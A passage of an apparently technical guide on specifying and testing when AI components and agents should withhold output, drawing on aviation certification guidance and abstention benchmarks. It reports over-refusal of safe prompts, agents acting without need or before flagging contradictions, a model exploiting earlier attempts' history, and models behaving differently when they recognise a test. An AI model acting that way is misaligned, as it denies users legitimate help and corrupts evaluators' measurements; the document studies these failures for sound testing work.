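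**The system is unsure.** A crumpled invoice may be legible to any clerk but difficult for a particular component. Chow's rule handles this with a confidence threshold, below which the system withholds its output. The invoice is still a positive case, but withholding the total carries a penalty of 1 unit and a wrong total carries a penalty of 10, so the system should withhold any total that is less than 90% likely to be correct. The tester can check this on positive cases by measuring whether totals returned just above the threshold are correct more than 90% of the time.

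**Policy forbids the output.** The buyer may want a person to read every invoice over 50,000, even if the component reads it perfectly. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, but it relies on the total the model read. If the model misreads 52,000.00 as 5,200.00, the code won't send the invoice to a person. A policy might also forbid a customer-support assistant from giving out another customer's address, which the assistant may well have on file.

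An input can meet several of these conditions at once, so the buyer should decide which condition takes priority. A cropped invoice in Polish might go first to someone who reads Polish, who can then ask the supplier for a complete copy.

### Data categories from aviation

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) develop the first of these reasons in more detail for aircraft systems in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They sort inputs by where they fall relative to the operating conditions and assign a response to each category.

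Their example is a component used during take-off. Its operating conditions are speeds from 0 to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

| Category | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: well inside the operating conditions | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Produce a correct output |
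| Edge case: one value at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Produce a correct output, and monitor extreme values |
| Feasible corner case: several values at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Same as for an edge case |
| Infeasible corner case: a combination that shouldn't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways | Treat as an outlier |
| Outlier: outside the operating conditions | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Keep it from the model, then flag a fault or switch to another function |
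| Inlier: faulty data that looks normal | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 feet by mistake | Cross-check against an independent source |
| Novelty: within every stated limit, but it should have been excluded | A normal speed and altitude in much warmer air than the training data covered | Find the missing condition during development, and check outputs for impossible values |

The correct response can differ between the model and the component. For a take-off below sea level, the model should receive no input, but the component should still produce an output by some other method. A tester deciding whether to accept the whole component should therefore treat such a take-off as a positive case.

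Inliers and novelties are the hardest to catch, because they look like nominal data. Kaakai and colleagues note that if a system could detect a novelty in operation, the developers would already have included the relevant feature in the operating conditions. For the invoice reader, an inlier might be a file in which the scanning software has joined the first page of one invoice to the last page of another. The result looks like an ordinary invoice, but comparing it with the purchase order could reveal the mistake. A novelty might be an invoice from a supplier whose new layout prints last month's balance where the total used to be.

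The categories come from a committee that was preparing an industry standard, and the paper illustrates them but does not test them. They cover only conditions that engineers can list as parameters. An invoice with no total would be hard to place in the table unless the engineers had listed "complete image" as a parameter.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's current guidance, a concept paper from March 2024, sets objectives for machine-learning components that partly match these reasons for withholding. Torens and colleagues report that developers should design the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the stated operating conditions, its outputs are within the expected performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. The system should also warn the user of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act. EASA describes these objectives as a first framework, not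 as definitive means of compliance.

Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft update of the concept paper that adds advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. It is harder to specify when a system should withhold output in those operations, because there may be nobody to take over.

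The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data, and the test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. They chose this function partly because it carries little risk, since the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

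Both approaches exclude machine learning from the most critical functions for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept it at assurance levels A and B, the two highest in aviation. The draft industry standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) has the same limit and covers only models that stop learning before they enter service.

Developers still have to work out exactly how to write the requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into operating conditions for its AI component. The applicant has to do that work, just as the buyer of an invoice reader does.

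### What a complete requirement contains

A complete requirement specifies what triggers withholding, what form the withheld output takes, what reason the component reports, how quickly it must respond and what happens next. For the invoice reader, the form is always an empty amount field, and the other details depend on the reason.

| Trigger | Reason given | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The document isn't a new invoice, or its language, supplier or currency is outside the operating conditions | "Outside range" | A clerk reads the document |
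| The total is missing, or a careful clerk couldn't expect to read it correctly more than nine times in ten | "Incomplete" | A clerk asks the supplier for a complete copy |
| The component's best total is no more than 90% likely to be correct | "Uncertain" | A clerk types in the total |
| The total is over 50,000 | "Needs approval" | A manager reads the invoice |

The component must respond within 20 seconds. If it doesn't, the payment program treats the invoice as "no result" and sends it to a clerk. Without a time limit, a component that gets stuck could leave an invoice unpaid for weeks without producing a wrong total. The clerk also needs a deadline, such as the end of the next working day.

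A trigger for withholding output should be something a person or program can check. Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over a drone's camera to imitate a faulty sensor. The blurred images had about the same brightness and colour saturation as normal ones but far fewer visible edges, with an edge score of at most 0.01 compared with at least 0.1 for the normal images. A tester can therefore check a requirement such as "withhold if the edge score is below 0.05", but not one as vague as "withhold if the image is poor". One flight with one kind of blur doesn't show that the same limit would work for rain or dirt.

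How a system withholds output matters most when an empty output already has a meaning. If the drone's monitor removes an image, the model marks no people in it, which could look the same as an empty landing pad. The design therefore includes a warning light and a counter of images removed in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can still see the camera picture and decide whether to land. The researchers have not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so this fallback depends entirely on the pilot.

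A component that works continuously also needs a rule for when output may resume. An aircraft flying at about 50 metres could cross the model's altitude limit every few seconds, switching the model's output on and off each time. The developers could require the aircraft to stay below 48 metres for ten seconds before output resumes.

### When two reviewers disagree

The buyer can test the requirement before testing the component. Two reviewers separately label the same inputs as positive or negative and write down which part of the requirement they relied on.

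Suppose two reviewers receive a photograph of an invoice with the foot cropped off, but with a net amount of 1,000.00 and tax of 240.00 still visible. One labels it a negative case because the total is missing. The other labels it a positive case and expects 1,240.00, because a clerk could add the two figures. Both have followed the requirement, which doesn't specify whether "missing" means that the total isn't printed or that nobody could work it out.

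A majority vote would label this photograph but leave the gap in the specification, so the next one like it would raise the same problem. The buyer has to decide what the component is for. Adding the two figures here is unsafe because the missing part of the invoice could have shown a discount or an earlier payment. The same figures would be safe to add on a complete invoice that doesn't print a total. The buyer could therefore write that the component may calculate a total only if the whole invoice is visible. The cropped photograph is then a negative case and the complete invoice a positive one, and the reviewers should recheck any earlier labels that the new wording affects.

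Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar gap in the take-off example. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which puts them outside the stated operating conditions. Either the developers never intended the component for cargo aircraft, or they set the speed limit too low. The limit alone doesn't show which is true, so they have to exclude cargo aircraft explicitly or raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5.

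Reviewers may also disagree because one overlooked a faint line, which a second look will settle. Or both may understand the requirement but disagree about whether a smudged digit makes the total 1,240.00 or 1,248.00. If the two readings are equally likely, the expected loss is 5 units for returning either one and 1 unit for withholding, so the case is negative. If the items and tax are legible and add up to 1,240.00, the case is positive. When the reviewers still can't agree, the tester can leave the case out of the scored test but should count such cases, because a large number suggests that the requirement is still too vague.

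## Designing cases in which the system should withhold output

The tester needs inputs that set off each trigger for withholding listed in the requirement. Testers get more useful cases by working from the limits in the requirement, or by taking a positive case and making one deliberate change that should cause the system to withhold output. Collecting odd files at random tends to produce easy cases and miss the ones near the limits.

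### Invalid partitions and boundary values

Software testers divide inputs into partitions, groups that the system should treat alike, and test a few inputs from each. A partition is valid if the system should process its inputs and invalid if it should reject them. For the invoice reader, German and English are valid partitions and every other language is invalid. An invoice in one currency is valid, and an invoice in two or more is invalid. The tester therefore has two negative cases, an invoice in Polish and an invoice that charges some items in euros and others in Swiss francs.

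Where a partition has a numerical limit, testers choose values at the limit and just past it, because developers often misplace a limit by one step. The buyer wants a manager to read every invoice over 50,000, so an invoice for exactly 50,000.00 is a positive case and one for 50,000.01 is a negative case. If a developer wrote "50,000 or more", the component would still handle invoices for 49,000 and 51,000 correctly, and only the invoice for 50,000.00 would reveal the mistake.

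Legibility has no numeric cutoff, but a tester can look for its boundary by blurring one clean scan in small steps until a careful clerk could no longer expect to read the total correctly more than nine times in ten. The last version before that point is a positive case, and the next is a negative case. A learned component may switch from answering to withholding anywhere in the series, so it's worth testing every version.

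Each negative case should break only one condition. If the tester submits a cropped Polish invoice and the component returns "no result", the language detector may have stopped the file before anything checked for a total. The tester still doesn't know whether the component detects a missing total. If it doesn't, it will invent totals for cropped German invoices once it is in use. The tester needs two separate cases, a complete Polish invoice and a cropped German one, and can check the reported reason to confirm that the right rule applied. The cropped German invoice should return "Incomplete", not "Outside range".

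Once the system handles each fault correctly on its own, testers can use an invoice that is both cropped and in Polish to check which reason for withholding output takes priority. The rule of one fault per case doesn't apply to positive cases, which can combine several valid conditions.

### Matched pairs

The tester can make the comparison more precise with a matched pair, a positive and a negative case that differ only in the feature that determines whether the component should return output. For example, the pair might be two photographs of the same German invoice, one complete and one with the bottom folded under to hide the total. If the component returns a total for the first and nothing for the second, the fold explains the difference. With two unrelated invoices, the component might have withheld the total because the layout was unfamiliar.

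Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 matched pairs for agents working in simulated environments. Each task has an instruction, a set of records and files, and a set of tools. To make the negative case, they changed exactly one of these, usually a single name, field or tool. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the positive task and declines the negative one, so an agent that always acts passes no pairs, and neither does one that always refuses. If an agent ignores the content and acts at random with probability $p$, its chance of passing a pair is

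$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The 17 models in the study, the newest from spring 2026, completed 80.6% of the positive tasks on average but declined only 59.1% of the negative ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On 16 of the pairs, nearly every model completed the positive task and at most one model declined the negative task. A model that completed the positive task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the negative one.

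### Unanswerable questions with a plausible answer

Many later negative cases follow the pattern of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for language systems. In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in its accompanying paragraph, so a system could pick the phrase that looked most related to the question without checking that it was an answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs didn't answer.

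Crowdworkers wrote these questions under two rules. Each question had to concern the subject of the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a careless reader could give the name of the Act.

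Unanswerable questions should be about the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph should contain a plausible but wrong answer to each, so that a system can't use shortcuts to identify them. If the questions were off topic, a system could reject any question that shared few words with the paragraph. If there were no plausible answer, a system asked for a company could withhold its answer whenever the paragraph named no companies.

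The best system scored 85.8 on the original test and 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5 and a system that always withheld an answer would have scored 48.9. Scores measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, with full marks for withholding an answer to an unanswerable question.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also tried two ways of generating negative cases automatically. The best score was 83.0 when they paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when they swapped names and numbers and replaced words with antonyms. The best score on the handwritten questions from the development set was 67.6. About half of all wrong answers to the handwritten unanswerable questions were the plausible answer that the crowdworker had noted, so the distractors worked as intended.

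*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a system had raised the score to 83% by 2019 after training on unanswerable questions that another model had written. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that the crowdworkers' questions in SQuAD 2.0 tend to be ones a confused person would ask, and that some would hardly occur to a person who hadn't read the text. In QuAC, where the questioner can't see the text, most of the unanswerable questions ask for something the text leaves out.

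For an assistant that answers questions about contracts, a tester could ask future users to write questions before they see the contract, so that some questions would naturally have no answer in it. Someone who has read the contract could then add questions that it appears to answer but doesn't.

### Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones

A good set also needs positive cases that look like negative ones. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and by 2023 users were complaining that some models also refused harmless ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill a Python process" (stop a running program). It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as one about killing a person.

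Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it declined to say how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. A small Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones, so it would look excellent if tested on the safe prompts alone. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and 97.5% of the unsafe ones.

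Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to single words rather than to the whole sentence. Meta removed the recommended system prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism appeared, and Mistral added a version with a protective prompt. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language model safety, later reused all 450 prompts.

The XSTest paper points out that a failure on its prompts reveals a specific weakness, but a good score doesn't prove that a model has good judgement in general. The prompts are short English questions, and some, such as those about discrimination against white grapes, are ones users would rarely ask.

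A valid invoice can resemble the documents that an invoice reader should reject. It might include a line for "preparing the quotation", or a printed footer about the charge for payment reminders. If the reader has learned to reject quotations and reminders by those words, it will withhold totals that it should return.

### Deleted information and false premises

A tester can turn almost any positive case into a negative one by removing something the answer depends on. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) did this for models that call tools in *When2Call*. They chose one piece of information that a tool requires and had a language model rewrite the user's request without it. For a weather tool that needs a place and a date, "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" would become "Will it rain tomorrow?", and the model should respond by asking where. They used only tools with at least two required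 pieces of information, since removing the only one would leave an empty question.

Deleting information from a test input doesn't work if the same information remains elsewhere in the input. An invoice total, for example, may also appear on a payment slip or in the code that customers scan to pay. Someone who hasn't seen the original should therefore try to find or work out the answer from the edited version.

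The deletion can also leave a trace. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) removed passages from an index that an agent searches, but the search tool still returned its usual number of results. Otherwise, the agent could have inferred from a shorter list that something was missing. Cropped photographs have the same weakness if every negative image is shorter than every positive one. The tester can crop the blank margin from some complete invoices so that the system can't infer the answer from the image's shape.

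A false premise is a statement or assumption in the request that the source contradicts or doesn't support. "When does the non-compete clause end?" is a negative case if the contract has no such clause. To create a matched positive case, the tester can add a non-compete clause with an end date to the contract and keep the question unchanged. The invoice reader receives no questions, but a supplier might upload a quotation headed "invoice", and the component shouldn't accept that heading without checking it.

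### Insufficient and conflicting sources

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. A negative case for such a system pairs a reasonable question with documents that don't provide enough information to answer it.

To help sort these cases, testers can use the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls documents sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to name Ali's country, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Testers can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer.

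The team labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels. They used the model to sort questions from existing test sets and found that the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of Musique questions marked answerable. A tester who borrows public questions as positive cases should therefore check them too.

Models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that came with insufficient documents. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or had learned enough to fill the gap in the documents. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being correct.

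Whether a question that the supplied documents don't answer is a negative case depends on what the buyer wants. A general research assistant may be allowed to use what the model already knows. An assistant that should answer only from a client's contract must withhold any answer the contract doesn't support, even a true one. Testers can avoid much of the confusion between what the model read and what it already knew by using private or invented facts that it can't have learned, and by avoiding yes-or-no questions.

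Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, spoiled good questions and sources in 176 ways, which they grouped into six kinds of defect.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The source gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for the chief executive, but the source doesn't name one |
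| False premise | The question concerns a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the source gives two people's salaries |
| Opinion instead of fact | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the source gives only their sizes |

They applied each defect at three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer at the lowest strength, which makes these positive cases close to the boundary, but it should refuse at the other two. The team started from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly, so that later failures would come from the defect and not from the difficulty of the question. This produced 1,600 cases with a single source, and a second set of 1,506 cases used several documents per question.

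Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the single-source negative cases, with 73.0% correct refusals, but scored only 36.1% on cases with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right defect. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-source cases that called for refusal, but it often named the wrong defect. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which a tester would have missed without the low-strength cases.

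Contradictions between sources were especially hard for the agents in AgentAbstain. In one task, a file's properties date it to 2024, but a central register lists the approved version as 2025. The agent should point out the conflict before writing its summary. On such tasks, models passed only 28% of the pairs on average.

### Requests that call for no action

Some negative cases for agents are very simple. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Red Hat, 2026) suggests sending the agent "Hello" and checking that it calls no tools, because an update can make an agent search the web in response to every greeting. The tester sets the expected tool calls to an empty list and runs the case eight times. An agent that has crashed also calls no tools, so the tester should also check that it replies to the greeting.

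AgentAbstain's eight types of trigger provide a fuller plan. The examples here are for an agent that pays suppliers.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Pay the supplier", with no supplier named |
| Ambiguous action | "Clear the Miller account", which could mean paying it or deleting it |
| Conflicting constraints | "Pay in full today, but don't let the balance fall below 5,000", when both are impossible |
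| High stakes | An order to send the whole balance to a new account |
| No suitable tool | A request for a refund when the agent can only make payments |
| Tool failure | The service that verifies bank details is down |
| Conflicting evidence | The invoice and the supplier's record show different bank accounts |
| Emerging risk | The agent finds a fraud warning on the supplier's file midway through the task |

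An agent can discover the last three only by using its tools, so the tester has to build them into the simulated environment. The tester should also put some triggers where the agent could act too early. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before flagging a contradiction in the user's rebooking instructions.

The best-known test of how models respond when no available tool is suitable is the irrelevance category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public ranking of models that call functions. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model should either say why no function applies or reply without a call. In a September 2024 table in *Hammer* (2024), the model ranked first overall handled 61.35% of these cases correctly, while a much smaller model in 16th place handled 79.76%. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models still averaged only 80.2%,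 and error rates among open models reached 37.5%.

Many BFCL cases pair a request with unrelated tools. Ross and colleagues therefore had a language model write requests that matched the tool's subject but that the tool couldn't fulfil, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool only retrieves student records. They also distinguished four responses: calling a tool, asking for more information, saying that the request is impossible, and inventing an answer. BFCL's irrelevance score counts only whether the model called a tool, so an invented answer can pass.

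The two tests can rank models differently. GPT-4o scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance cases and GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.6%, but their accuracy on When2Call was 61.3% and 64.3%. For irrelevance cases, *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, accepts either a polite refusal or a direct answer. According to its judging instructions, some of these cases are general-knowledge questions, for which a direct answer is appropriate. The tester's rule for what counts as withholding therefore has to cover direct answers too.

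Sometimes the agent has the right tools but nothing needs doing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026). The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. When told to reproduce the bug first and make no change if it was gone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 88.5%, up from 60.5%.

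The new instructions didn't reduce the agents' success with ordinary unfixed bugs, so a test with only fixed and unfixed bugs would have shown no drawback. Gloaguen and colleagues added 150 positive cases that closely resembled the negative ones, in which an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly. Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases without the new instructions and in 81.3% with them.

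### How far outside the operating conditions to go

A case just outside the operating conditions is more likely to distinguish a good component from a poor one than a case far outside them, which nearly all components will usually get right.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, compared two kinds of irrelevant tool in five open models with reasoning turned off. When they paired requests with tools at random, the models called the irrelevant tool in at most 0.16% of cases. They then chose tools that accepted the details in the request but did the wrong job. For instance, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. The tool needs a game and a region, and the request supplies both.

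With these look-alike tools, the models made the wrong call in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. The rate reached 90.4% when the researchers added more details shared by the request and the tool. Replacing one of the tool's inputs with something the request didn't mention cut the wrong calls by 58% for one model and 83% for another, so the matching details helped cause the errors and were not just a sign of harder questions.

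The model that had a 0.16% error rate on random pairs had a 40.04% error rate on look-alikes. At those rates, a tester who tried 100 random pairs would probably see no errors and accept the model, while one who tried 100 look-alikes would see about 40 errors.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when a system had to choose a function from a list. Adding up to 62 unrelated functions to the list barely changed the system's accuracy, and none of its 29 wrong choices was an unrelated function. It chose correctly 98.4% of the time, but it was right in only 52.0% of a separate set of 100 cases that tested whether it could tell if any function applied.

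Testers should still include a few distant cases, because they take little effort and an error there can be embarrassing or dangerous. A learned component can fail on an input that any person would find easy, as when a speech recogniser writes sentences for a silent recording.

How far out the tests should go also depends on the part of the component that decides whether to withhold output, since it too works only over a limited range of inputs. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) recommend stating separate operating conditions for the uncertainty estimator, which estimates how reliable the model's output is. Its range is often wider than the model's, because it is supposed to work on inputs the model can't handle. They argue this from engineering experience and don't test it.

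The invoice reader's model has to read only German and English, but its language detector has to handle every language a supplier might use. A detector that easily recognises Polish might still mistake Dutch for German and pass a Dutch invoice to a model that nobody has tested on Dutch. Dutch invoices are therefore better negative cases than Chinese ones, though the set should include some of each.

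Sicking and colleagues suggest working out the estimator's range in two ways and comparing the results. Developers set limits on features they can describe, such as lighting and traffic type for a car's camera. They also collect example scenes that they consider clearly inside the range, clearly outside it or on the border. If a scene falls on the wrong side of the limits, the developers have set a limit badly or overlooked a feature.

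Testers can base the range of test inputs on what could reach the component. If the upload page accepts any image, the test set should include an unrelated one, such as a wedding photograph. If the page blocks audio files, the tester only needs to check that the block works. If unsuitable inputs can still reach the component and it does not reliably withhold output for them, the buyer needs another safeguard to catch them first.

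### Giveaway cues

Negative cases sometimes share a feature unrelated to the reason for withholding. A system can then pass the tests by reacting to that feature, but it will fail in use, where the feature is absent. For example, some of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions contain an added "never" or "unconditionally". If answerable questions rarely used such words, a system could learn to withhold an answer whenever a question contained one.

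The tester can look for cues of this kind with a baseline that leaves out the part of the input that decides the case. For the contract assistant, the tester could train a simple classifier on half of the questions, without the contracts, and use it to predict which of the remaining questions are unanswerable. If half of them are, and the wording contains no cues, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 questions to classify, chance alone would rarely put its score outside 43% to 57%. A score of 70% would mean that the wording reveals many of the negative cases, and the words the classifier relied on should show how.

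For the invoice reader, the baseline might use only the file size, image dimensions and camera name. If it can pick out the negative cases, the tester may have photographed all of them with the same phone.

Matched pairs help here. If both cases in a pair use the same question and differ only in the contract, the question can't reveal which case calls for withholding output. The edited contract still might, for instance through a gap in its clause numbering, so the tester should also run the baseline on the contracts alone. A result near 50% rules out only the cues that this classifier could find.

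Deleting every case that contains a cue would leave an unnatural test set, so it is often better to add positive cases with the same cue, such as answerable questions that contain "never" or legible invoices photographed with the same phone as the illegible ones.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Even careful teams label some cases wrongly. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer. Ross and colleagues estimated that 92% of their questions were sound. An expert approved 93.1% of the sampled RefusalBench cases with a single source and 88.3% of those with several documents. For AgentAbstain, three reviewers each checked 100 pairs and approved between 94% and 98%.

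Mislabeled negative cases can make a worse component outscore a better one. If 7 of 100 negative cases are really answerable, a component that behaves perfectly will answer those 7 and score 93%, while one that withholds on everything will score 100%.

To find mislabeled negative cases, the tester can run several good components on the negative cases and look for those where all the components give the same answer. Components that independently produce unsupported answers will often produce different ones, so agreement suggests that the input does contain the answer. But a plausible distractor can also lead them all to the same wrong answer, so a person has to check. The tester can also mix positive and negative cases and have people answer them without seeing the labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 human answers per question in this way.

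Using a language model to check the labels is cheaper but less reliable. Muhamed and colleagues had several models write spoiled cases and then judge one another's work. On the single-source set, the models approved 91.0% of their own cases and 82.1% of other models' cases on average. Agreement between two judges was sometimes barely better than chance, with a kappa as low as 0.061, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team therefore kept only the cases that every model approved, and acknowledged that the models might all miss the same errors.

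Requiring all reviewers to agree also makes the set easier, because they are most likely to disagree about cases near the boundary, and those cases distinguish best between components. In RefusalBench, cases with ambiguous or missing information were the hardest to get approved, which left the multi-document set uneven. The tester should therefore count disputed cases by type and write replacements for any type that has nearly disappeared.

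### Cases that a model recognises as a test

A language model may respond differently to an input that looks like a test. Few real invoices come from "Example Ltd" for exactly 1,000.00, and a model trained on many published tests may withhold output more reliably for such an invoice in the acceptance test than for a real one in use.

The tester can replace the artificial names and amounts with realistic ones and rerun the cases. A change in the rate of withholding suggests that the model was reacting to the artificial details. If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can also search it for remarks about being tested, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

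Developers may also have trained their models on published cases or close imitations. Ross and colleagues noted in 2025 that scores on BFCL's irrelevance cases were already approaching the maximum, and that models trained on similar data could still do poorly on When2Call. RefusalBench and AgentAbstain generate new cases on demand, which prevents a model from memorising the answers. However, the model could still learn the typical ways in which the generator spoils an input, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. A buyer should keep the acceptance cases private and replace any that the supplier has seen.

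Generated defects also tend to be tidier than real ones, such as a straight crop instead of a crumpled invoice photographed in a dark van with the driver's thumb over the total. The buyer probably already has real examples among the invoices that clerks had to send back, and some of them belong in the test.

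## Grading and scoring both kinds of case

After the run, a grader decides what the component did in each case. A grader can be a few lines of code, a language model or a person. Anthropic recommends code wherever it works, a model where responses vary too much for code, and people mainly to check the other two.

### Status codes

The invoice reader is easy to grade because it returns a record with an amount and a reason. If the amount is empty, it withheld output.

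An amount of 0.00 counts as output, because the payment program would treat the invoice as settled. A record that gives the reason "Uncertain" alongside an amount of 1,240.00 should also count as output, because a payment program that reads only the amount will pay it. The safest check is to pass each record to a test copy of the payment program and see whether it would pay the invoice or treat it as settled.

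A crash also leaves the amount empty. The requirement treats no response after 20 seconds as "no result", so a crash counts as withholding. The tester should still count crashes separately, because a component that crashes on every photograph would do well on negative cases until somebody fixed the bug.

On positive cases, the code compares the amount with the expected one. An overly strict comparison will reject correct totals, such as "1.240,00", which is how a German invoice writes 1,240.00. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the team fixed several such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. A tester can catch these mistakes early by giving the grader a known correct result for every case. For a negative case, that result is a record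 with no amount.

### Checking that no action took place

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The same applies to negative cases. An agent that asks which of a supplier's two bank accounts to use may already have paid one of them.

The grader should therefore compare the payment records before and after the run. This comparison would still miss a payment that the agent made and then reversed, an email it sent, or a payment it attempted while the test bank's server was down. Searching the tool log for forbidden calls would find all three. Calls that only look something up should stay off the forbidden list, since the agent has to open the supplier's record to discover the second account.

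Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. A short list of forbidden calls avoids this problem because it allows every other approach.

Each run also needs a fresh environment. A payment left over from the previous run would look like wrongful output, and the agent might learn how to behave from a leftover file. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts.

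### Judge models for free text

A contract assistant replies in sentences, so the grader has no field to check. The simplest grader searches for phrases such as "I don't know", but people and models decline to answer in too many ways for a list of phrases to cover.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared a rule-based grader with two judge models on short factual questions. The rule-based grader searched the first sentence for abstention phrases and, if it found none, checked the answer against a list of accepted answers. On 240 randomly chosen replies, it agreed with carefully checked labels 83.8% of the time, while the judge models agreed 97.1% and 95.4% of the time. On 60 replies where the rule-based grader and the better judge disagreed, the judge matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the rule-based grader matched them 10.0% of the time.

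The choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. Two of Moon's scores for one model differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that difference came from how abstentions were recognised. Two of the study's main findings did not hold when the rule-based grader replaced the judge.

The judge needs the question, the response and a written rule for what counts as output. It shouldn't see whether the case is positive or negative, since that could sway its reading of an unclear response. Anthropic suggests allowing the judge to answer "Unknown" and using a separate call for each thing to be graded. A person can then read the responses marked "Unknown".

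Some responses are hard to grade even with a good judge. For example, "The notice period is probably three months, but I can't be certain" counts as output under the strict rule for acceptance tests. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention more leniently, so a tester who borrows its judge has to replace that definition. The judge should decide whether the response contains an answer the reader could act on, regardless of how confident it sounds.

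When a question can be only partly answered, the response may need two grades. Suppose a user asks for the notice period and the penalty for leaving early, but the contract specifies only a notice period of three months. AbstentionBench allows a partial answer to count as abstention, but a tester can instead treat the question as one positive and one negative case that share a response. "Three months, and the contract doesn't mention a penalty" passes both. A response that gives the correct notice period but invents a penalty passes only the positive case.

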